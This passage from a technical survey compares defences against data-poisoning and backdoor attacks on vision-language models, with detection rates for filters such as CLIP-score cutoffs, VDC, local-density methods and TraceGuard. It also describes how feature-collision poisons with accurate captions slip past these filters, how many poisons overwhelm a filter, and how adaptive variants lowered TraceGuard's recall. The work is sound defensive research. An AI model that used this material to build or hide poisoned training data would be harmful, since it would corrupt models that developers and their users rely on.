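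Like the two-encoder test, CGD compares a possibly misled model with an outside one, but its results don't carry over to that test. For attacks with true labels, CGD looks for pictures that fit their label unusually well in a classifier trained on the poisons. A frozen target encoder hasn't been trained on them, and a feature-collision poison should fit its caption unusually badly there. CGD also marks a picture if either of its two signals is present, whereas the two-encoder rule needs both a low score and a normal one. CGD's success rates also include the effect of retraining, so they don't show how cleanly the losses separated the poisons.

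*MirrorCheck* (2024) uses several independent encoders to check pictures that users submit to a trained model, rather than training data. It generates a new picture from the model's caption and compares it with the submitted one. If an alteration has misled the model, encoders that the alteration doesn't affect should produce dissimilar embeddings for the two pictures. In one test on UniDiffuser, a model that can caption images, the average similarity with one encoder was 0.72 for clean pictures and 0.50 for pictures from a targeted attack. With ten encoders, the averages were 0.67 and 0.42, so the gap widened only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25.

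An attacker who expects a two-encoder test may try to mislead both encoders. MirrorCheck counters this by choosing its encoders at random from a larger pool and adding noise to them. A developer who screens training data can vary only the independent scorer in this way, because the target encoder must be the one the model will use.

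## How much clean data does a cutoff discard?

A cutoff on image–caption scores can discard almost none of a dataset or as much as nine-tenths of it, depending on the captions and how strictly the developer sets it. With web data, discarding many pairs can improve the trained model, because many of them added little to its training. With a small, carefully made fine-tuning set, most of the discarded pairs are good examples. In both cases, poisons are so rare that nearly everything the filter removes is clean.

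### Why innocent captions score low

Most captions in web datasets are alt text, which website owners attach to pictures for screen readers and for browsers that can't display the image. Much of it doesn't describe the picture. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 10.9% of the home-page images with alt text had only something like "text" or "blank". Other owners fill alt text with keywords for search engines. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) gives "Image Not Found" as a caption unrelated to its picture, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds boilerplate and spam.

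A caption can also be true without describing much. "Italien - Ligurien", another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, names a place but doesn't describe the picture. Proper names like this are common. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) could not identify the language of 1.27 billion of the 5.85 billion captions in *LAION-5B*, and found that many of these name products or places. Other captions mention only one object in a busy scene.

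Some accurate captions score low because of the encoder. The original CLIP was trained on English text, so it may give a good Japanese caption a low score. Accurate captions can also score low when their subjects, which may well include dashboard warning lights, were rare in the training data.

Text inside pictures, which can inflate the CLIP score, is also common in web data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the text in the image matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the visible objects did. The captions were unrelated to their pictures in 3.7% of pairs, but all 500 pairs had already passed LAION's CLIP filter, so the share in a raw web crawl is presumably much higher.

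### Good pairs that score below bad ones

*Sieve* (Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2024) shows four cases in which a noisy caption does not score lower than a good one. A cutoff can therefore discard clean pairs with good captions while keeping pairs with noisy ones.

| Caption | What the picture shows | CLIP score | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A view of the interior pool" | An indoor swimming pool | 0.23 | Good |
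| "The Great Sphinx of Giza" | The Sphinx and the pyramids | 0.25 | Good |
| "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" | A living room with a couch | 0.30 | Bad |
| A news sentence about an evacuation and a road closure in Pennsylvania | A construction site with water coming out | 0.31 | Bad |

Any cutoff between 0.25 and 0.30 would get all four wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that because CLIP learned from similarly noisy web pairs, it may associate a picture with the kind of text that usually appears near it, such as a travel headline next to a hotel room. Accurate captions can score low if CLIP rarely saw such pairs or saw similar pictures with unrelated text.

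Four chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and the road-closure caption arguably fits its picture in part. The training results are better evidence. Combining the CLIP score with a second score and keeping the top 20% of pairs produced better models than CLIP-score filtering alone. The average improvement across 38 tests was 2.6% with a pool of 128 million pairs and 1.7% with a pool ten times larger. The CLIP score's errors are therefore common enough to affect a model.

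### What LAION and DataComp threw away

LAION-5B, released in 2022, began as about 50 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded around 90% of them by removing English pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28 and other pairs with a score below 0.26. The dataset went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. LAION later released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

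In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tested whether such losses are worthwhile. They gathered 12.8 billion image–text pairs from the web, filtered them in different ways and trained a new CLIP model on each filtered dataset, using the same amount of computation each time. Keeping roughly the top 30% by CLIP score worked better than keeping much more or much less.

| Filter | Pairs kept | Accuracy on ImageNet | Image–text search | Average of 38 tests |
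|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION's English rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, and pictures similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

ImageNet is a standard set of labelled pictures of a thousand kinds of object, so an average over it can hide damage to a rare subject.

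Because the amount of computation is fixed, a strict cutoff that misses the poisons makes them a larger part of the training. With no filter, training uses each pair once. With only 30% of the pairs left, it uses each one more than three times, including any poisons that survive. The benchmark doesn't measure this effect.

Filtering by CLIP score a second time can reduce accuracy. Maini and colleagues took 64 million LAION pairs that had already passed one CLIP cutoff and kept the half with the higher CLIP scores. ImageNet accuracy fell from 26.3% to 25.7%. When they instead masked the text in the images before scoring and kept the top half, accuracy rose to 32.5%. Both filters discarded the same amount of data, so the difference came from which pairs they discarded.

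### Who loses the most data

*Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's top-30% rule to 12.8 million pairs and compared how often different groups passed. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample and passed 48% of the time. Since 30% of all pairs passed, non-English captions must have passed about 20% of the time. Among those, captions in Western European languages passed most often. Websites with non-Western country domains also tended to lose more data.

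The audit found that captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. It also used commercial software to estimate age and gender in pictures with one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female in the raw data, and 63.9% more after filtering. The filter removed particularly many pictures of older women and younger men. But the filter doesn't always favour the majority. When the audit grouped faces by their similarity to a reference set with self-reported race, pictures in the White group passed less often than those in the Black and Latino groups, and pictures in the Asian group passed least often.

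These are guesses about the people in the pictures, and the audit doesn't establish that CLIP scores otherwise identical pairs differently. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, perhaps because accurate descriptions help them sell pictures. Whatever the cause, the model is trained on fewer examples from the groups that lose most.

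Uneven losses can also help an attacker. Correctly captioned photographs of check-engine lights might keep a model from learning that the light means low fuel. If the scoring encoder handles dashboards badly, a cutoff could remove many of these photographs but leave the poisons in the data.

### Cutoffs in current use

Developers still use the CLIP score, but increasingly as a first step. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) treats DataComp's top 30% by CLIP score as the baseline to beat. Dead links had already removed almost a third of the 12.8 million pairs before any filter ran. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) keeps the top 70% by CLIP score, then tests individual phrases in the captions to reduce the data to half its original size.

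*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a dataset of about 10 billion pairs from Facebook and Instagram. It applies a cutoff of 0.25 with MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP, and resamples the data to balance concepts. Balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7% in one comparison. In another, filtering and a change to the training labels together raised it from 71.7% to 72.8%. The pipeline in *Youtu-VL* (2026) also starts with CLIP scores, then balances concepts, searches for rare classes and generates new captions.

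Some projects rely less on the original image–caption pairing. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) chose 85 million images by matching them to a list of concepts, without using the images' own captions to balance the set. In a *HalDec-Bench* (2025) experiment, a vision-language model scored 5 million generated captions, and the researchers kept about a million. These projects filter for quality, and their published results don't show what happens to poisons.

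### Why fine-tuning data scores differently

In a fine-tuning set, people or models have usually written each caption for its picture, so few captions resemble "Image Not Found". A low score is therefore more likely to come from an unusual picture or a caption the encoder handles poorly.

*SD-MAR* (2026) built pictures and text for training models to reason across several images. A lenient cutoff of 0.15 removed only 6 of 2,074 pairs in one set, and none of the 2,990 and 937 pairs in the other two. The scores weren't high, though. In the smallest set, the highest score between an edited picture and its prompt was 0.270, so LAION's English cutoff would have discarded all 937 pairs if the encoders are comparable.

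Other made-to-order captions score much higher. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) measured a median CLIP score of 0.303 for 22,000 captions averaging 150 words. Adding errors to the captions lowered the median only to 0.294. In 43% of the pairs the score didn't change, because the error came after the part of the caption that fits in CLIP's text encoder. A cutoff that caught many of these false captions would also have removed a large share of the original ones.

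*Graph-Based Captioning* (2024) scores each sentence of a long caption, averages the scores, and discards the captions whose averages fall in the lowest 5% of the dataset. This avoids using a cutoff from web data, but it removes 5% of the captions even if all of them are good.

### Fifty poisons among 3,500 clean pairs

Suppose a developer filters 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisons, and the filter performs as it did on Nightshade, with 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate. It would flag about 350 clean pairs and 24 poisons, so only about 6% of the flagged pairs would be poisons. About 26 poisons would remain in the data.

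Shan and colleagues got a precision of 63% at those same rates because poisons were far more common in their test. The ratio of clean pairs to poisons worked out earlier implies that about 27% of their test pairs were poisons, compared with 1.4% in the example. Recall and the false positive rate can stay the same in data with fewer poisons if the pairs are otherwise similar, but precision falls.

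In the example, half of the flagged pairs would be poisons if the filter flagged only about 24 clean pairs. This requires a false positive rate of 0.7% with no loss of recall.

### How many poisons the filter has to remove

Precision describes the cost of filtering. Whether the attack still works depends on how many poisons are left. If an attacker adds n poisons and k are enough for an effect, the filter has to leave fewer than k, so its recall must satisfy

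R > 1 − k/n

If a dataset contains 200 poisons and 30 are enough for the attack to work, the filter has to remove more than 85% of them. Thirty is realistic for Shadowcast, which succeeded more than 60% of the time with that many, though fewer may still work some of the time.

The next table gives estimates of how much clean data a cutoff with this recall would discard. They assume that the scores of clean pairs and poisons follow bell curves of equal width, with means 1.2 standard deviations apart, as Nightshade's rates imply.

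| Poisons added | Recall needed to leave fewer than 30 | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Over 40% | About 7% |
| 100 | Over 70% | About 25% |
| 200 | Over 85% | About 43% |
| 500 | Over 94% | About 64% |

An attacker who can add more poisons can therefore force the defender to choose between a filter that misses too many poisons and one that discards too much clean data. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so the percentages are rough. Filtering out Shadowcast's poisons would probably discard more clean data. By the earlier estimate from Li and colleagues' scores, removing even half of them would discard about 23% of the clean pairs.

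An average recall of exactly 85% isn't enough either, because it leaves 30 of the 200 poisons on average, and so 30 or more about half the time. If the filter catches or misses each poison independently, an average recall of 90% reduces that chance to about 2%. But poisons made by the same method, with similar captions, probably tend to pass or fail together, and the defender would then need a higher average recall to keep the chance that low.

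### Choosing the cutoff

Fixed cutoffs differ from encoder to encoder, even within the CLIP family. According to *Who's in and who's out?*, DataComp's top 30% starts at a score of 0.281 with the smaller CLIP model and 0.243 with the larger one. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses 0.20 with a multilingual version of CLIP. A developer who copies a cutoff from another project can't predict how much data it will discard without scoring the new data first.

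For a small fine-tuning set, it is safer to set the cutoff at a percentile of the dataset's own scores, because the developer can then decide how many examples to discard. But this discards the most from the topics and languages the encoder scores lowest.

Separate cutoffs for each concept would spread the loss more evenly. LAION-5B used a crude version of this, with a lower cutoff for captions that weren't in English. But removing a fixed percentage of each concept's pairs can leave most of the poisons in place. If 50 poisons and 10 clean pairs make up all the captions about low-fuel lights in a dataset, removing the lowest-scoring 10% takes out 6 pairs, so at least 44 poisons survive even if the encoder ranks every poison below every clean pair. The developer should instead set the cutoff from trusted pictures of the same concept, so that the filter can remove the whole group. Rare concepts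 are the hardest to protect this way, because ten trusted pictures are too few to show where the lowest 5% of scores begins.

*TuringViT* (2026) avoids an absolute scale by also measuring how well a caption stands out from other captions and how selectively the image matches it. A relative score could help detect feature collisions if it were computed with the target encoder. In that encoder, an altered image of a fuel light should match captions about check-engine lights better than its own caption, so the comparison would have to include such captions.

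Developers can also keep doubtful pairs and give them less weight. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026) tested this on pairs of sound and video. Removing poorly matched pairs made search results worse than training on everything, and the stricter of two cutoffs did more harm. Weighting the pairs by how well they matched improved the results. Weighting keeps useful clean data, but any poisons also stay in the training set, with reduced influence.

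People can review flagged pairs instead of discarding them automatically, but this takes time. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about three hours to review the 374 flagged pairs in the example. At the same pace, reviewing the 9 million pairs that a top-30% rule removes from a pool of 12.8 million would take about 75,000 hours. Software can do some of this work, but it also makes errors. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), an automated judge rejected 497 of 500 randomly matched captions, but also 57 of 500 original ones. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 400 of the example's 3,500 clean pairs, more than the cutoff does.

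Since the captions of feature-collision poisons are true, reviewers have to check whether anything visible explains the low score. *Sage-Med* (2026), on medical training data, already separates captions that an editor can repair from mismatches that can't be reliably corrected. A poison check would need another category, for accurate captions with no obvious reason to score badly. Suppose reviewers find an ordinary fault in four-fifths of the 350 clean pairs and in none of the 24 poisons. That would leave about 70 clean pairs with the poisons and raise precision from 6% to about 25%. The developer could discard that group and lose 2% of the clean data instead of 10%, although the 26 poisons that the filter never flagged would remain in the training set.

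## What do questions, generated captions and neighbouring pairs add?

A CLIP-score cutoff filters each pair using one number computed from that pair alone. Three other filters use more evidence. VDC prompts a vision-language model with questions about the picture and compares the answers with the text. Local-density detection searches for pictures with unusual surroundings in embedding space. TraceGuard compares the pictures most like a given picture with the captions most like its caption.

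Li and colleagues tested VDC, local density and TraceGuard on Shadowcast. VDC missed most of the poisons, local density caught half but did not weaken the attack, and TraceGuard caught all of them. However, TraceGuard's result depended heavily on the choice of encoder, and its signal may come more from the captions than from the altered pictures.

### Asking questions about the picture

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, describe a filter for pictures with wrong class labels. It has three steps.

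1. Write questions. Some are general, such as a request for a brief description. Others depend on the label, and a language model writes them. For the label "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly.
2. Have a vision-language model answer the questions from the picture.
3. Compare the answers with those the label implies. Software looks for "yes" or "no" in the answers to specific questions, and ChatGPT judges the descriptions.

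VDC scores each pair by the share of answers that fit the label, so a pair with four fitting answers out of five scores 0.8. It removes pairs that score below a cutoff.

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on six backdoor attacks that changed the labels of the poisoned pictures. It found 99.9% of the poisons while removing 2.75% of clean pictures from one dataset and 1.55% from another. But a feature-collision poison gives the vision-language model little mismatch to detect. If the model's own encoder represents the altered picture as people see it, the model will identify a lit fuel light, which matches the caption.

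On Shadowcast, VDC removed 14% of the poisons and 23.41% of the clean pairs. On MP-Nav, it removed the same share of clean pairs but no poisons. If the earlier estimates of 100 Shadowcast poisons and 20 MP-Nav poisons are right, random removal at that rate would catch 14 or fewer of the Shadowcast poisons only about 2% of the time, and would miss all the MP-Nav poisons about 0.5% of the time. VDC therefore seems to have rated the poisons as more believable than the clean pairs. The poison captions state one plain fact about the picture, whereas a long clean description contains many details that a model might fail to confirm.

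VDC's general question produces a generated caption. Captions generated by an independent model have the same weakness, because they can expose a poison only if the alteration misleads that model. BLIP's captions for Nightshade images often named what people see in them. CASCADE's generated embedding likewise helps only if the alteration misleads the model that produces it.

A defender could instead have the model they are about to train describe each image. The description is based on the target encoder's features, so it should identify the altered fuel light as a check-engine light, contradicting the caption. This check would also work for models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B that have no matching text encoder, and it would use the patch features that the language model receives. The idea needs testing, and it can work only if the model already recognises both concepts before this training.

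### Unusual neighbourhoods

Local-density detection ignores the caption, so a true caption can't protect a poison from it. Huang and colleagues embed the pictures and measure how isolated each one is. Let d(q) be the distance from picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The simplest filter removes the pictures with the largest d(q). A second one, SLOF, compares that distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours:

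SLOF(q) = the average of d(q) / d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o

Suppose k is 2, d(q) is 0.6, and the two neighbours have distances of 0.2 and 0.3. The ratios are 3 and 2, so SLOF, their average, is 2.5. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a high value means the picture is in a sparser area than its neighbours. DAO, the third filter, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fill locally.

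The embeddings come from a CLIP model trained on the suspect data. The model learns the attacker's trigger as a strong feature, which moves pictures containing it into a separate cluster, far from the clean ones. Because poisons are also rare, most of a poison's nearest neighbours in a random batch of about a thousand pictures are clean and distant.

DAO worked well even when the captions were true. On the label-consistent attack, it had an AUROC of 0.9706 with one type of image encoder. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining lowered the attack's success rate from 95.0% to zero, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 17.1% to 16.7%. With another type of encoder, the AUROC was 0.7082, though the attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

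Shadowcast lacks both conditions that make this detection easy. It has no shared visible trigger, and LLaVA's frozen encoder never learns from the poisons. The poisons are also less rare. With 100 of them among about 3,500 clean pairs, a batch of 1,024 would contain about 29, so a poison's nearest neighbours could all be other poisons. (Huang and colleagues report that their filters still worked with up to 10% poisons, so rarity may matter less than the encoder.)

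In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the local density filter removed 50% of the Shadowcast poisons and 4.97% of the clean pairs. That is ten times the share of poisons that random removal would have caught, but the attack's success didn't fall, presumably because the 50 or so remaining poisons were enough. The filter caught 10% of the MP-Nav poisons.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the same filter caught only 4.80% of the poisons in a patch backdoor while removing 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.99 on a similar attack with one of their encoders. Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs for the patch backdoor, compared with 2.3 million in the original study, and a CLIP model trained on so little data may not learn features good enough for the filter.

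### TraceGuard's argument and its main measurement

TraceGuard starts from what an attack needs in order to work. An attacker can make every pair look plausible, Li and colleagues argue, but a few dozen poisons must still push the model in the same direction, so they have to share some pattern. Let κ be the smallest change in the model that counts as success, ε the share of poisons in the data, and I(z) the combined influence of the poisons that share pattern z. If there are m such patterns, and R is the part of the change that they don't explain, then at least one pattern must satisfy

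I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm)

This holds because the largest influence can't be smaller than the average. The argument assumes that R alone is too small for success.

The bound gives a reason to examine groups, but it doesn't guarantee detection. It concerns influence on the model being trained, while TraceGuard uses only embeddings from public encoders. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat detection as something to test.

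Their basic measurement is Neighbor Support. For pair i, find the k pictures most similar to its picture, then average the similarity between its caption and theirs:

S(i) = (1/k) × the sum of cos(caption i, caption j) over the k nearest pictures j

Here is an invented example with k = 3.

| Picture | Captions of the three nearest pictures | Cosines with its own caption | Neighbor Support |
|---|---|---|---|
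| Clean fuel light | Low fuel, fuel gauge, dashboard | 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Altered fuel light, collision holds | Engine fault, engine warning, repair | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.55 |

The second picture has low support because its neighbours are check-engine lights. In an encoder unaffected by the alteration, its neighbours would be other fuel lights and its support would be about 0.80. TraceGuard also computes the reverse, starting from the k most similar captions and comparing their pictures. In the experiments, k is 10.

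Neighbor Support compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions. The two encoders therefore don't have to share an embedding space, although Li and colleagues always used matched pairs of encoders. A defender could combine the image encoder of any vision-language model with a separate text encoder that accepts long captions, which would avoid two of the CLIP score's limitations. The dataset would still need enough pictures of the original concept to serve as neighbours.

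TraceGuard has four other kinds of measurement.

- **Neighbor Disagreement** compares two routes through the data. One goes from a pair to a similar picture and then to a caption similar to that picture's. The other goes to a similar caption first and then to a similar picture. The score is high if the routes end at different pairs.
- **Image-Text Support Gap** measures how much less similar a pair's neighbours are in the other medium. Captions that closely resemble each other but belong to dissimilar pictures produce a large gap.
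- **Text-Span Frequency** finds the most common short phrase in a caption and reports how much of the dataset contains it.
- **Text-Span Erasure Gain** deletes one phrase at a time and records the largest resulting rise in Neighbor Support.

Neighbor Disagreement also depends on how concentrated the endpoints are. If each route spreads its endpoints evenly over m pairs and the two groups of pairs don't overlap, the score is √(2/m), which is 0.14 for 100 pairs and 0.45 for 10. Tight groups therefore score higher, and poisons with similar captions may form a tight group.

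### From measurements to removal

Neighbor Support, measured in two directions, and the four other measurements give six numbers for each pair. TraceGuard uses these numbers to list the pairs to remove.

1. Rank the dataset by each measurement and convert the ranks to percentiles.
2. Combine the percentiles into five rankings. One joins the two directions of Neighbor Support, one uses Neighbor Disagreement alone, two combine Erasure Gain with another measurement, and one takes each pair's most suspicious percentile out of all six.
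3. Count how many of the five rankings place the pair in their top 10%. This count runs from 0 to 5.
4. Choose the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts.
5. Try several cutoffs on that ranking, from 1% to 70% of the dataset. For each share p, let c be the average count above the cutoff minus the average below it. Keep the cutoff with the largest p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1.
6. Look for a better set. A phrase that is common among the suspects but rare elsewhere can define one, and so can a sharp drop in a measurement just below a small top group.
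7. Remove the set with the largest difference in average counts, or the set from step 5 if no alternative qualifies.

In step 5, for example, suppose c is 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.7 for the top 10%. TraceGuard compares 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 with 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, so it starts with the top 5%.

Step 6 can greatly change which pairs are in the set. On MP-Nav, the initial set contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean pairs. The final set contained all the poisons and 4.4% of the clean pairs.

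### Results on Shadowcast

The table shows Li and colleagues' results for each filter, including the effect on the trained model. Changes are in percentage points.

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean pairs removed | Change in attack success | Change in clean-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0% | 5.18% | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| VDC | 14% | 23.41% | −0.17 | +1.67 |
| Local density | 50% | 4.97% | +0.50 | +0.83 |
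| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.39% | −97.00 | −18.83 |

TraceGuard's rates are consistent with it removing exactly 10% of a dataset of 3,439 clean pairs and 100 poisons. The 354 removed pairs would include all 100 poisons and 254 clean pairs, so about 28% of them would be poisons. This is a very good result for a filter with no knowledge of the attack. On MP-Nav, it also removed every poison, along with 4.45% of the clean pairs.

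Neighbor Disagreement alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons and 75% of the MP-Nav poisons, with a cutoff that removed 5% of clean pairs. If only 10 of 100 Shadowcast poisons stayed in the data, the attack would probably fail most of the time. But these figures come from the separate experiment whose CLIP-score results conflict with the main benchmark, so its poisons may be somewhat different.

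The loss of 7% of the clean data did not cause the 18.83-point fall in clean-task performance. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues removed all the poisons and kept every clean pair, and the score was 69.50%, compared with 90.17% without filtering and 72.00% with TraceGuard. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen clean pairs and kept the poisons, the score was 93.00%.

The poisons had apparently raised the score. They are correctly captioned pictures of the destination concept, so training on them gives a model practice at naming it, which may well improve its clean-task score. If so, the clean data alone would have produced a score near 70%. MP-Nav shows the same pattern, as the score falls by 14.17 points after TraceGuard and by a similar amount when only the poisons are removed. Each control is a single training run, but the differences are large. A developer who judged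 filters only by clean-task scores would have preferred the ones that left the poisons in.

### Collision or repeated text?

TraceGuard could be responding to altered pictures that have the wrong neighbours, or to a group of captions that all promote the same idea. Shadowcast's captions would form such a group even if nobody had altered the pictures.

Exact repetition of a phrase doesn't seem to be the main signal. Text-Span Frequency caught only 2% of the Shadowcast poisons at a 5% false positive rate, and the typical poison scored lower on it than the typical clean pair. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the score uses only the most common phrase in each caption, and a stock opening such as "the image shows" could occur in far more clean captions than "low fuel" does in 100 poisons. But the final removal is also evidence against phrase repetition as the main signal. It appears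 to cut a ranking at 10%, one of TraceGuard's preset shares, and pairs selected by a shared phrase would match that share only by chance.

Broader similarity among the captions probably matters a lot. Li and colleagues measured how closely each caption and picture resembles its nearest neighbours. The poisons' captions were much closer to their neighbours than clean captions were, while their pictures were about as close to their neighbours as clean pictures were. This difference alone could produce a large Image-Text Support Gap, which caught 70% of the poisons.

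Neighbor Support mostly failed to reveal the collision, although it should do so most directly. If the scoring encoder had placed the altered fuel lights among check-engine lights with ordinary captions, the poisons' support should have dropped. Instead, the median poison had slightly more support than the median clean pair in both directions. The collision may have carried over to the scoring encoder for a minority of poisons, since 17% had support from their picture neighbours as low as that of the lowest 5% of clean pairs.

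There is some evidence that the altered pictures also affect TraceGuard's measurements. Li and colleagues made weaker versions of Shadowcast, which used the same number of poisons but succeeded 10% and 55% of the time. As the attack got stronger, the poisons' scores moved further from those of clean examples. If the captions stayed the same, their similarity can't explain that trend, so the alterations must have contributed.

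Running TraceGuard on the same captions with the unaltered pictures would settle most of this. If it still removed the pairs, the captions would be causing the removal. An honest contributor who adds a hundred well-captioned photographs of one subject would then look much like an attacker. Innocent repetition can even have the same effect as an attack. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. They recovered a pattern linked to this caption from a public CLIP model, and adding it to other pictures made the model match them to the cake caption 98.92% of the time.

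### Where TraceGuard fails

The choice of encoder makes a very large difference. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other encoder pairs, keeping all other settings the same.

| Encoder pair | Shadowcast: poisons / clean pairs removed | MP-Nav: poisons / clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% / 7.39% | 100% / 4.45% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.28% | 0% / 11.28% |
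| CLIP RN50 | 2% / 5.09% | 0% / 5.03% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.90% | 100% / 53.30% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.39% | 0% / 9.65% |

Only the default pair caught both attacks without discarding about half of the clean data. CLIP ViT-B/16 differs from it mainly in cutting pictures into smaller patches, yet it missed nearly all the poisons. Recall is either complete or close to zero, probably because TraceGuard selects a single set as suspicious and sometimes selects the wrong one. With CLIP ViT-B/16 it removed the same share of clean pairs in both datasets, perhaps the same ordinary group each time. Without known poisons to test on, a defender can't tell which encoder has found the right set.

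TraceGuard also removes data from poison-free datasets. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs when the data came from a single source and 20% when it came from a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41.42% of the pairs from CC3M but only 5.73% of those from one part of COCO, another captioned dataset. Instruction-tuning sets often combine several sources, so this can happen in practice. If no cutoff meets the conditions in step 5, the procedure still uses the smallest one, so it cannot report that a dataset is clean, and the fact that it removed some pairs is not evidence of an attack.

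Results for small numbers of poisons are also unstable. When Li and colleagues varied the share of poisons in BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but missed every poison at each of the four rates tested below 5%. In the main benchmark, it had caught every BadCLIP++ poison, even though the published rates imply that only about 0.3% of that dataset was poisoned. The two datasets used different samples of pairs, so the perfect recall may not hold for other samples. Two attacks in the same dataset can also interfere with each other. When Li and colleagues combined BadCLIP++ with a patch backdoor, TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.67% of the patch poisons.

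Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can sometimes defeat it. Against versions of MP-Nav made to evade it, recall was between 75% and 100%, and wherever recall fell, the attack succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. Evasion worked better for a text-guided backdoor. In one version, recall fell from 100% to 12.67% and attack success after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%, though the attack was no weaker before filtering. None of these tests used Shadowcast.

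All of these figures come from one 2026 preprint. Li and colleagues say they will release the code once a venue accepts the paper. Until then, other researchers would have to rebuild the method from its description. The encoder results suggest that small differences in a rebuilt version could change the outcome, so the perfect recall on Shadowcast needs independent confirmation before developers rely on it.

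### Density filters on preference data

Jian and Yang tested the three local-density filters on DPOison-VL, their attack on preference tuning. The poisons in the test were altered pictures of cars and traffic lights. The table gives the share of poisons that each filter caught when it removed 5% or 10% of the data.

| Filter | CLIP ViT-B/32, 5% removed | CLIP ViT-B/32, 10% removed | CLIP ViT-L/14, 5% removed | CLIP ViT-L/14, 10% removed |
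|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5.00% | 10.00% | 5.00% | 10.00% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DAO | 0.16% | 0.81% | 0.33% | 0.98% |
| SLOF | 3.50% | 8.46% | 4.88% | 12.93% |

SLOF did about as well as random removal, and the other two did far worse. The poisoned pictures were evidently less isolated than the clean ones, because they all show one of two subjects and several poisoned examples can come from the same photograph.

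In this setting, the preferred answer in every poisoned example really is better. The attacker alters the picture so that training on the example changes the model in a chosen direction. Unlike in Shadowcast, the picture's features don't have to resemble those of another concept. A filter designed to find collisions could therefore miss these poisons even if it worked perfectly on Shadowcast.

The filters also ran under different conditions from those Huang and colleagues recommend. Jian and Yang used frozen CLIP encoders that had never trained on the poisons, so the poisons had not formed a learned cluster that the filters could detect. Li and colleagues found a similar result for Shadowcast with a frozen encoder, where the density of neighbouring images caught 3% of the poisons at a 5% false positive rate. Density in a frozen, independent encoder is a poor signal for both attacks.

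These results don't test TraceGuard's central idea, because density filters use only the pictures. The preferred answers in DPOison-VL's poisons repeatedly describe a car as blue or a traffic light as green, and a method that compares text neighbours with picture neighbours might detect this pattern. It might equally remove unpoisoned examples about blue cars. Jian and Yang did not test TraceGuard, VDC or the CLIP score on their poisons.
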